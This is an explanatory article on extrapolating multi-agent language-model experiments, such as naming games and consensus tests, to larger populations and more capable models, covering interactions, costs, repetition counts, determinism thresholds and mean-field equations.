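# Extrapolating multi-agent AI experiments to larger populations and more capable models

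## What is being extrapolated: population size, model capability and collective outcomes

In multi-agent AI experiments, researchers record what happens when several copies of a language model (a system trained to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) interact. The copies may debate a question, play an economic game or settle on a shared word. Researchers usually run a few to a few dozen copies of a cheap model, while the systems they want to understand may contain thousands of copies of a more capable one. Extrapolating means using the results of the small experiment to infer how the larger, more capable system would behave.

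Large multi-agent systems are plausible because software is easy to copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances, and they expect those instances to interact more often as adoption grows. Testing one instance reveals little about what happens when instances interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

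### Agents choosing between two names

A naming game that Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran with four different models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* illustrates most of the vocabulary. At each step, two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ, then sees its partner's choice. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and its instructions never mention a wider population. Even so, the whole population nearly always ends up using one word.

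An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly receives information, chooses an action and affects what other agents see. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four parts: the model, the actions open to it, its memory, and the rule that turns its history into a next action. Two experiments that use the same model may have different agents because the other parts can differ. For testing purposes, Reid and colleagues treat even a reworded prompt or one extra software tool as making a different agent.

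*Population size* (N) is the number of agents in the whole system. *Group size* (n) is the number that meet in one game or task. In the naming game, n is 2 whether N is 10 or 10,000. The literature often mixes these up (the "group size" in the title of the naming-game paper is N), so it helps to check which one an experiment varied. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compares cooperation games with 4 and with 64 players, which is a change in n. The number of others each agent *observes* can differ from both. A naming-game agent sees one partner at a time and holds at most five encounters in memory.

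A *collective outcome* is a quantity measured on the whole population, such as the share of agents using the first word or the time until everyone agrees. One outcome can rise while another falls, and agreement does not guarantee a good decision. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up study in which groups of AI agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

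*Capability* means how well a model performs tasks on its own, by some stated benchmark or index. Kim and colleagues use a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests on which their nine models score between 42 and 71. Models that behave alike in isolation can behave differently in groups. In the naming game, the four models had nearly identical starting tendencies when given the words "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". So moving to a more capable model in practice means replacing one model with another, which also changes everything else that differs between them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares 13 models to test whether collective behaviour follows capability at all.

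All the naming-game populations were *homogeneous*, meaning that every agent ran on the same model. This simplifies the mathematics, but real systems may bring together agents from several companies.

The last term, the *mean-field limit*, describes a very large population in which each agent responds to population averages and random fluctuations vanish. Random fluctuations shrink as the population grows. If every agent picked a name by tossing a coin, the share choosing the first name would typically differ from one half by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, and by half a point among 10,000. For the naming game, Flint and colleagues track the fraction of the population in each possible memory state instead of following individual agents. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 such states. A deterministic equation gives the change in these fractions over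 time, and it does not include the population size N. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that answer questions, tracking the fractions that are correct, uncertain or hallucinating.

Even a large population is not always described well by its average. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that this depends on what each agent perceives. If all agents react to one population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, the error from replacing them with a single average agent shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If they react to their own neighbourhoods, the error can level off or even grow as N increases.

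### Larger, with what held fixed?

"What happens in a larger population?" is an incomplete question, because something else nearly always changes along with N.

Adding agents to a population can change how many others each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent's view stays the same size however many agents there are. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) uses a different choice between two arbitrary options. One agent at a time receives a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then picks its own. Each agent's view therefore grows with the population, from 49 names in a population of 50 to 999 in a population of 1,000.

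The two experiments found nearly opposite effects of size. Larger naming-game populations were more certain to settle on one particular word, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that agreement became unreachable in practice above a certain size. Differences in what the agents could see probably explain a large part of this contrast, but the naming game also has memory and a payoff, which the other experiment lacks. Predicting how a planned system of 5,000 agents will behave therefore requires first working out which of the two experiments it resembles.

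Resources raise the same problem. If a researcher gives each agent a fixed amount of computation, the total grows with N and the experiment measures whether more workers help. If the researcher fixes the total instead, each added agent leaves less for the others, and the experiment measures whether splitting the work helps. Kim and colleagues fixed the total by matching the maximum number of reasoning rounds across systems, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. A poor result for a five-agent team under that rule is not direct evidence of how five agents would perform if each had as many rounds as the lone agent.

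Even "the same total" can mean different things. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that under the matched limits of Kim and colleagues, single agents took an average of 7.2 turns and centrally coordinated teams took 27.7. The paper's own protocol enforces a limit on all the text a system generates, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents, and adds a separate comparison in which teams have no limit.

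Per-agent and total figures can also move in opposite directions. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to a small software team at first lowered the amount of text each agent consumed. Beyond an efficient range of team sizes, consumption per agent rose again along with the total. Someone extrapolating from only the small teams would have wrongly predicted that consumption per agent would keep falling.

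### Why measuring each axis separately fails

Y(N, c) denotes the collective outcome in a population of N agents with capability c, with everything else held constant. An experiment measures Y at a few combinations of N and c, and extrapolation estimates Y at a target combination outside the measured range. Besides the data, this estimate requires an assumption about how Y changes between the measured points and the target.

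The effect of population size can depend on how capable the model is. De Marzo and colleagues estimated a *consensus limit* for each model, the population size above which a group stops reaching full agreement in any practical time. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for the more capable GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that population size and capability act independently. A team that tests a cheap model at several population sizes, tests a strong model in a small group, and adds up the two effects can therefore mispredict how a large group of strong models will behave.

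| | 25 agents | 150 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** (Llama 3 70B) | full agreement | splits into factions |
| **Stronger model** (GPT-4 Turbo) | full agreement | full agreement |

The top row comes from a single run, in which 150 Llama agents split and a group of 25 from the same population then agreed quickly. The bottom row follows from GPT-4 Turbo's limit and fits with the runs at 50, 500 and 1,000 agents, which all reached agreement.

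Now suppose that nobody had measured the bottom-right cell. Score agreement as 1 and a split as 0. Going from 25 to 150 agents costs the weaker model 1 point, and at 25 agents the stronger model gains nothing over the weaker one. Adding the effects predicts 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, a split. The actual outcome is agreement. Statisticians call the missing piece an interaction, here

Y(150, strong) − Y(150, weak) − Y(25, strong) + Y(25, weak) = 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1,

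and the formula contains all four cells, so no three of them can reveal it.

The interaction between population size and model capability does not have a predictable sign. In this table, better models tolerate larger populations. But Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task, adding agents tended to make results worse, so on their tasks better models gained less from additional agents. The effect of population size can also differ between models of similar general ability. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource held up in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones, so small-group tests can mislead someone choosing a model for a larger population.

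### Trends, crossovers and transitions

How risky an extrapolation is depends on the shape of the curve between the measured sizes and the target.

A *smooth trend* follows the same pattern across the whole range. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, when agents follow the majority strongly enough, the time they take to agree grows with the logarithm of N. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 then adds as much time as going from 10 to 100, so a few small runs are enough for a decent forecast.

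In a *gradual crossover*, one mechanism replaces another over a range of population sizes. GPT-4o agents in the naming game had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". The probability that a population settled on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. Flint and colleagues simulated these populations using the model's recorded choice probabilities, which makes large N feasible. Early luck mostly decides the result in small populations, but the pull of coordination replaces it as N grows. A straight line through the two smallest sizes, plotted against the logarithm of N, gives an impossible probability of 1.18 at 1,000 agents. A similar error in an unbounded quantity would go unnoticed.

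An *abrupt transition* has a sharp threshold. The standard example comes from the physics of magnets, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their models fit it. The majority force (β) measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. In an infinite population, opinions stay evenly split when β is below 1, and a lasting majority forms when β is above 1. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity, the average opinion settles at 0 when β = 0.9 and at about 0.5 when β = 1.1. Finite populations blur the threshold somewhat, but measurements taken well to one side of it still give little indication of what happens on the other.

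A qualitative change, meaning a change in the kind of outcome, can happen without an abrupt transition. In the naming game, single Llama agents favoured the word "straight" over "gay", while populations of six or more favoured "gay". Such a reversal could occur even if the probability of choosing "gay" rose smoothly past one half as the population grew.

### Three kinds of claim

The same experiment can serve as evidence for claims of very different strength.

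The weakest claim is that something can happen. One well-documented run establishes it, and the artificiality of the set-up hardly matters. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, defends laboratory psychology along these lines, building on the psychologist Douglas Mook's distinction between "what can happen" and "what does happen". On their view, an experiment can test a theory without resembling the outside world. This is a fair defence of toy games with two names. It also implies that the theory of why size matters carries over to a larger population more than the measured numbers do.

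Estimating how often an outcome occurs requires repeated runs because the agents' choices are partly random, and the resulting rate describes only the conditions tested. Flint and colleagues ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times at N = 24. Those runs establish the rate for 24 agents with those prompts and that memory length, but not for 2,400 agents.

A claim that something will happen in deployment needs a further argument that the real system matches the experiment in the respects that matter. Reid and colleagues argue that tests before deployment cannot establish this on their own, and they recommend moving from simulation through isolated trials and small pilots to monitored use. They suggest allowing for the remaining uncertainty by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. For example, if 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the planned-for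 failure rate would be 10%. They say the factor should depend on the analyst's confidence in the simulation but give no values for it, so the 5 is a judgement.

Claims tend to move up this scale as N grows, because there are fewer runs at the population sizes of most interest. De Marzo and colleagues measured how long GPT-4 Turbo agents took to reach agreement, using five runs at most population sizes, three at 500 agents and one at 1,000. The single run shows that 1,000 agents can agree, but not how often they would.

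## How cost limits the number and capability of agents in experiments

Each time an agent makes a choice, the experimenter sends a request to a language model and usually pays for the text involved. Providers count text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. They charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes. The cost of an experiment at one population size is

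cost = R × T × N × k × (a × p_in + b × p_out),

where R is the number of repetitions, T the number of rounds, N the number of agents and k the number of requests per agent per round. Each request involves reading a tokens at price p_in and writing b tokens at price p_out.

In the formula, doubling N doubles the cost only if a and T stay the same, and a often grows with the population.

### When every agent reads all the others

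In De Marzo and colleagues' consensus experiment, an agent receives one line for each other agent, with that agent's random three-character name and a letter for its opinion. It replies with a single letter. Each agent updates about ten times before the run stops.

Suppose that the fixed instructions take 200 tokens and each listed opinion takes 5. Rounding the N − 1 listed opinions up to N, an agent reads 200 + 5N tokens per update, and the population makes 10N updates. A run therefore uses

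10N × (200 + 5N) = 2,000N + 50N² tokens.

That is 225,000 tokens with 50 agents and 52 million with 1,000. Having 20 times as many agents requires about 230 times as much text, because there are more readers and each has a longer list to read. The squared term is the larger of the two above 40 agents.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the company's competing model. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for GPT-6 Luna, a small model.

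| Cost of reading | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1 run | $1.80 | $416 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 runs | $36 | $8,320 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 1 run | $0.02 | $5.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 20 runs | $0.45 | $104 |

One-letter replies add very little to this cost, but reasoning before the reply can add a lot, since providers bill it as written text. If each agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning per update, the cost of the Astra run rises from $1.80 to about $12 with 50 agents, and from $416 to about $616 with 1,000 agents. Reasoning costs more than reading the list until the population reaches roughly 460 agents.

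Most research groups can afford a single run for $416, but a useful experiment needs many runs. Twenty runs at each of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 agents would cost about $11,000 on Astra without reasoning, and the largest size would account for three quarters of that. Testing a second prompt or a second model doubles the total. Cutting repetitions at the largest size saves the most money, and researchers have done this.

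Discounts for slower processing are hard to use when agents must act in sequence. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for requests that can wait for batch processing, and OpenAI takes 30% off Astra requests that it may complete at any point within two hours. But in the consensus experiment, each agent has to see the choice made just before its own, so the 10,000 updates of a 1,000-agent run must happen one after another. If each update took the full two hours, the run could take more than two years. Letting all agents update at once would reduce the run to ten steps, but it would change the experiment because agents would be reacting to slightly outdated opinions.

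Providers also charge less for rereading text that a model has recently processed. For Astra, the price drops from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens. This discount lowers the cost of fixed instructions but saves little on the list of opinions, because every line of the list changes whenever De Marzo and colleagues swap the two opinion labels. They do this randomly between updates to cancel the models' preference for one letter.

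Running time also limits experiments. At two seconds per request, 10,000 requests in sequence take about five and a half hours. Itkin estimates that a single run of a thousand-agent society costs up to tens of dollars and takes up to tens of hours, and argues that this puts studying population size out of reach for most researchers.

### When agents meet in pairs

In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, the number of tokens read does not grow with the square of the population, because an agent's prompt stays the same length as agents are added. If each prompt is 400 tokens and each agent makes ten choices, 50 agents read 200,000 tokens in total, about the same as in the consensus experiment, and 1,000 agents read 4 million. The 1,000-agent run costs $32 on Astra, compared with $416 when every agent reads all the others.

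The cost per round is proportional to N, the number of agents, but the total also depends on how many rounds the agents take to settle on a word. Flint and colleagues define a round as N meetings, or 2N choices, and stop a run after 1,000 rounds if the agents have not settled. A run in which 1,000 agents never settled would require 2 million live calls and cost about $6,400.

Runs that fail to agree are the most expensive because they use every allowed round. A tighter limit on rounds saves money, but runs that would have agreed later then count as failures to agree. In an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, 50 Llama 3 70B agents were clearly moving towards full agreement when they reached the limit of ten updates.

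### What researchers give up

Although De Marzo and colleagues had free credits from OpenAI, they left Claude 3 Opus out of their comparison of population sizes because of its price. Opus was one of two models, out of five, whose agents agreed in every run with 50 agents, so the comparison lacks one of the models most likely to reach agreement in large groups. To cut costs further, they started with 10 agents, increased the number, and stopped testing a model once its majority force was clearly below 1. This is a sensible way to find a limit, but it would miss any recovery in majority force at larger sizes.

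Flint and colleagues limited what agents could say to reduce costs. They tried a version of the naming game in which agents add short justifications for their choices, and the main effects of population size remained. They used the version without justifications for most of the work because, they explain, adding justifications costs substantially more and limits the population sizes and statistical precision they could reach. They also ran their three open models on a single graphics processor, after rounding each model's internal numbers to 4 bits.

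*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* cuts the number of requests in another way. A model writes a strategy in ordinary language, then translates it into code, and the code plays all 20 rounds. The 9,216 strategies in the study needed about 18,400 requests. For just one mix of selfish and cooperative agents, asking 256 agents for a new decision in every round of 200 games would have taken more than a million. A coded strategy can respond to other players, but only in situations its logic covers. The study also used small models, and it set their reasoning effort low explicitly to control costs. One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, costs an eighth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2.

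Other researchers keep live calls but test a narrower range of population sizes or models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests eight models on tasks that require information held by other agents, with ten agents per run and five runs per model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) runs most of its experiments with 50 agents and tests five population sizes on three smaller models.

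| Study | Population size (N) | Models | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, level of agreement | 50 | Five, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus | 20 runs |
| De Marzo and colleagues, time to agreement | Up to 1,000 | Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo | 5 runs, but 3 at N = 500 and 1 at N = 1,000 |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to about 10,000 | Phi-4, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o (recorded probabilities) | 1,000 runs at N = 24 |
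| *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, size check | 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 mini | 3 pairs of opinions |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | 4, 16, 64, 256 in one game | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini (coded strategies) | 200 games per mix |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 | Eight, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 runs |

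Two experiments in the table combine hundreds of agents with hundreds of repetitions, and both replace live model calls, one with recorded probabilities and the other with coded strategies. Among the live experiments, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear only in groups of ten, while one experiment used 1,000 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model for its time. No experiment in the table uses a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, although Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand.

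This pattern also makes studies hard to compare. If researchers use weaker models to afford larger populations, a difference between small-population and large-population studies could come from either change. Separating the two effects requires testing the same models at several population sizes. The naming-game researchers argue that testing one group size is not enough, in an announcement by City St George's, the London university where two of them work. They name populations of mixed models and realistic networks as the next steps, and both would add conditions to pay for.

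### Cheap models can behave differently

A cheap model can safely replace an expensive one only if the two behave alike in groups. In the consensus experiment, groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents reached it in none. A researcher who tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo to save money would have concluded that 50 agents cannot agree.

Yadav and colleagues found that groups of o3-mini agents completed 50% of the achievable tasks, while groups of the more capable o3 completed 17%. A researcher who uses a cheaper model therefore cannot correct for it by assuming that the expensive one would perform better.

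Experimenters who lower a model's reasoning effort to save money can also change the size of the effect they are measuring. Itkin fitted simplified household agents to decisions by the model DeepSeek and placed 100 of them in a simulated economy. The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when DeepSeek had decided without reasoning and −0.73 when it had reasoned first, given the same economic figures.

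The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interacting AI systems, wants test environments that hold realistic numbers of agents and capture how frontier models behave. Its *Sandboxes and Testbeds* acknowledges the tension between these aims and suggests distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, as possible stand-ins. Checking whether a stand-in behaves like the original costs little when there are few agents. In the worked example, 20 runs with 50 Astra agents cost $36. But a match at 50 agents is weak evidence of a match at 1,000, since Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both reach agreement at 25 agents but behave differently by 150.

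### What a handful of runs can miss

A run with 1,000 agents produces thousands of individual choices but only one collective outcome. The choices influence each other, so they cannot replace repeated runs.

The naming game researchers could afford many runs, and their results show how much an experiment with only a few can miss. Ten GPT-4o agents settled on "African" over "White" in 72% of runs, so an experimenter with five runs would see "African" every time with probability 0.72⁵, or about 19%, and might report that the result is certain. With 100 agents the rate was 98.1%, so about 91% of five-run experiments would contain no exception. Missing the rare outcome matters a great deal if it is the dangerous one, though it may not matter to someone interested in the typical outcome.

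If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in R independent runs is (1 − p)^R. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible probability for an outcome that never occurred in those runs. After five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. This limit falls to 14% after 20 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. The 20 successful runs of GPT-4 Turbo at N = 50 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in eight.

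The number of runs needed to estimate an average depends on the model. Yadav and colleagues report an average of 102.8 completed tasks for o3-mini, with a 95% confidence interval of ±17.3, and 161.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an interval of ±2.9. Five runs are plenty to show that o3-mini groups outperform o3 groups, which completed 34.4 tasks, but would not be enough to detect a 10% change in o3-mini's performance between two population sizes. Halving the interval takes about four times as many runs.

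Two runs with 1,000 agents should resemble each other more than two runs with 50, which is a reasonable argument for spending little on repetitions at large N. But the size at which chance stops mattering differs between models, and even between pairs of words given to the same model, so a single run at N = 1,000 cannot show whether 1,000 agents are enough for chance not to matter.

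## Why chance matters less in larger populations

Agents choose partly at random, so two runs of the same small experiment can end differently. In the naming game, Flint and colleagues found that this unpredictability fades as the population grows. Above a certain size, called the *determinism threshold*, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The threshold varies enormously between models and between pairs of words.

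### A biased random walk

A random walk, a process that moves one step at a time in a random direction, gives some intuition for why population size matters. Suppose N agents start evenly split between words A and B, and one agent switches words at each step. The switch is towards A with probability p = 0.52 and towards B with probability q = 0.48. The process stops when every agent uses the same word, so A needs a net gain of N/2 agents to win.

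This is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, and lecture notes from Columbia University give the general formula. When both ends are equally far away, it simplifies to

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^(N/2)).

| Agents (N) | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.9999 |

The bias is the same in every row, but it has more time to act in a larger population. After s steps, bias has added 0.04s agents to A's count on average, while luck has typically moved the count by about √s in either direction. After 100 steps, bias contributes 4 agents and luck 10. The two are equal at 625 steps, and after 10,000 steps bias contributes 400 agents and luck 100. A population of ten usually reaches one end long before step 625. A population of 1,000 starts 500 agents away from either end and almost never gets there by luck.

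A weaker bias needs a larger population to have the same effect. With p = 0.502, it takes about 1,000 agents for A to win 98% of the time. This is one reason to expect models that look almost equally neutral to have very different determinism thresholds.

The random walk is only an illustration. In the model Flint and colleagues use, agents have memories and their leaning changes during a run. Ten GPT-4o agents settled on "African" rather than "White" in 72.0% of runs, and a random walk matches that figure if p is 0.547. The same walk predicts that 100 agents will settle on "White" about once in 13,000 runs. In the simulations, they did so about once in 50 runs. The walk correctly predicts that the rarer outcome becomes rarer in a larger population, but extrapolating from it would badly underestimate how often that outcome occurs.

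### How neutral agents come to favour one word

The walk assumes a bias from the start, but agents in the naming game can develop one as they play. Three members of the same team, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, discovered this in an earlier version of the game, reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They had 24 agents choose among ten letters of the alphabet, using live calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama. Populations of every model settled on a shared letter, and all but the oldest Llama did so within 15 rounds. Tests with up to 200 agents, and with all 26 letters, also ended in agreement.

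Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, though each would have won about a tenth of the runs if the letters were interchangeable. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents showed no significant preference among those letters when they had no history.

To trace where the preference came from, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to the letters Q and M and recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each short history. On its first choice the agent picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. It almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, habits that do little to favour either letter.

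The asymmetry appears at the third encounter, among agents that failed to match their partners in the first two. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, returns to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it returns to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M is 56.3%. Partners of these agents therefore see M more often, so pairs are more likely to match on M and repeat it. A test of single agents with empty memories would find no preference, because the preference lies in how the model responds to past encounters.

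A serious objection to this line of work is that the models were presumably trained on text about coordination games, so they may be reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same move after a match as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they questioned identified the game as having just two players. Agents that rigidly kept the first word that worked would also block agreement across a population, because different pairs would settle on different words.

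The objection seems strongest against treating agreement as a discovery. It is much weaker against the effect of population size, because knowing that such games end in agreement does not tell us which word wins, or how often it wins among 10 agents and among 100. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the 2025 code makes agents discard competing words after a match, which makes repetition almost automatic. In the 2026 model, a new encounter replaces the oldest one, whether or not the words matched.

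### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

In the 2026 study, Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They tested Phi-4, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They define individual bias as the probability that an agent with an empty memory picks a given word, and collective bias as the share of runs in which the whole population settles on that word.

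Comparing the two gives three patterns:

- **Amplified bias:** Agents lean towards a word, and populations settle on it more often than that leaning alone would suggest. This happened with "Mexican" over "American" in both Llama and GPT-4o populations.
- **Induced bias:** Agents start out neutral, but populations favour one word. "African" over "White" is the main example.
- **Reversed bias:** Populations settle on the word that individual agents disfavour, as when agents leaning towards "straight" end up agreeing on "gay".

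The bias in the induced cases has to come mostly from how agents respond to their memories, rather than from a starting preference too small to notice. Flint and colleagues count agents as neutral only if their first choices are within about one percentage point of an even split. Among 100 agents, luck alone typically moves the share of first choices by five points, so a starting preference of about one point could not produce agreement on "African" in 98% of runs.

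Standard naming-game theory supports this reading. When Flint and colleagues gave simulated agents a fixed bias that did not depend on memory, they got amplification but not induction or reversal. A forecast based only on agents' first choices would therefore miss the induced cases and predict the opposite outcome in the reversed ones.

The models also differed at the same population size. With 24 agents, Llama populations settled on the same word for each word pair in nearly every run, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild collective preferences. Individual Qwen agents were close to neutral, yet their populations ranged from almost no preference to a strong one. A population of 24 was therefore large enough for chance to mostly average out with Llama, but not with GPT-4o.

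### How the outcome changes with size

For all four models, larger populations were more likely to settle on the favoured word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. They call its rival the weak word. Among GPT-4o agents, for example, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% with 3 agents to 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

How long populations take to agree helps explain the change. In a small population, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the population agrees on it within a few rounds. Medium-sized populations sometimes agree this quickly, but in other runs they stay mixed for a long time while the agents' responses gradually push them towards the strong word. As populations get larger still, agreement on the weak word takes longer than agreement on the strong one, and eventually populations stop agreeing on the weak word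 at all.

The population size at which chance stops affecting which word wins was as low as 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Quadir says in the university's announcement of the study that the largest simulated population was a million agents, so even the highest threshold is well within the tested range. But a researcher who had tested only 100 or 200 Qwen agents would have seen each word win in some runs and had little idea how many more agents it would take to make the outcome certain.

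These thresholds are approximate, because whether a word wins "every run" depends on the number of runs. In the random walk with p = 0.52, the chance that the weak word wins drops below one in a thousand at about 173 agents, and below one in a million at about 345. An experimenter who did more runs would report a higher threshold for the same process. If the weak word is the dangerous outcome, the chance of it winning that someone is willing to tolerate matters more than the published threshold.

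Size can also change which word is ahead, as when Llama populations switch from "straight" to "gay" at six agents. In very small populations, the result mostly reflects which word got ahead early, which depends on the agents' initial preferences. In larger ones, agents go through more varied histories before one word wins, and their responses to those histories favour "gay". An experiment with five agents would therefore predict the wrong word for larger populations, and repeating it would only reduce the uncertainty about populations of five.

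### The equation for a very large population

In the mean-field limit, a deterministic equation for the fraction of agents in each memory state can take the place of simulated runs. Flint and colleagues write x_k for the fraction in state k, and their equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

With time measured in encounters per agent, the term −x_k accounts for agents leaving state k, since every encounter adds something to memory. The double sum accounts for agents arriving. Two randomly paired agents are in states i and j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that their meeting moves the first agent into state k. (An agent that lands back in the state it left appears in both terms, which cancel.)

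The language model's response probabilities determine P_k(i, j) in the equation. Suppose an agent in state i says "African" with probability 0.9 and an agent in state j says it with probability 0.6. Both say "African" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The first agent's memory then gains a match on "African" and, if it was full, loses its oldest encounter. The other three combinations have probabilities 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04, and each leads to a different new memory. Repeating this calculation for every pair of states gives the complete set of equations, which always produce the same path from the same starting point.

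A *fixed point* is a set of fractions at which arrivals balance departures, so the fractions stay constant. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only that word is certain to repeat it. There are two such points, one for each word.

A population at a fixed point may not stay there. Suppose everyone uses "straight" and a few agents start saying "gay". The fixed point is *stable* if those agents soon return to "straight", and *unstable* if they convert others faster than they return. Flint and colleagues test for stability by keeping only the terms that matter for very small deviations and calculating how fast the deviations grow or shrink. For Llama agents agreed on "straight", they report a growth rate of 0.255, which means that a small deviation doubles after roughly three encounters per agent. In a *marginal* case, the rate is practically zero, and this calculation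 cannot show whether the fixed point is stable.

| Model and words | Agreement on the first word | Agreement on the second word | Large populations settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White" / "African" | stable | stable | "African" |
| Llama, "straight" / "gay" | unstable | stable | "gay" |
| Llama, "old" / "young" | marginal | unstable | neither |
| Llama, "less" / "more" | unstable | unstable | neither |

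The second row is easy to understand because only one agreement can last. The first row is more puzzling because a GPT-4o population that agreed on "White" would stay there. The explanation is that each fixed point has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting conditions from which the population ends up at that point. All populations in the experiment start with empty memories, which for GPT-4o puts them in the basin of "African". A very large population follows the equation's path and always ends at "African". In a small population, a run of lucky matches can carry the agents into the basin of "White".

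When both agreements are stable, large populations reliably reach the same one only if they start in the same way. Agents that start with memories from an earlier task, or that join a population with an established word, could settle on the other agreement however many of them there are. A small experiment that starts from empty memories would not be a good guide to how these agents behave.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that population size can therefore determine whether a shared behaviour counts as a norm. On its definition, a shared behaviour is a norm only if the same group could have settled on something else. Repeated runs of a small population produce different words, so the winning word can count as a norm. Above the determinism threshold, every run produces the same word, so that word no longer counts, even when agreement on the other word would be stable if the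 population ever reached it.

### Populations that never agree

In the last two rows of the table, a large Llama population cannot sustain agreement. Small populations do agree on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more", because a chance swing of a few agents is enough to include everybody. Chance swings in a large population are too small to do this, so the population keeps using a mixture of both words, and the share of runs that reach agreement falls as N increases.

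Flint and colleagues stopped each run after 1,000 rounds, but that limit does not explain these failures. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100,000 rounds, and no population of 1,000 or more agents agreed on either pair when any agent could meet any other. De Marzo and colleagues also found groups that became less orderly as they grew, but their agents saw the opinions of the whole population.

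Qwen populations choosing between "husband" and "wife" showed the opposite pattern, in which large populations always agreed but a few small ones did not. Agreement on the strong word is stable here, while agreement on the weak word is marginal. Chance sometimes moved a small population towards the weak word, which it could not settle on, but never moved a large population that way.

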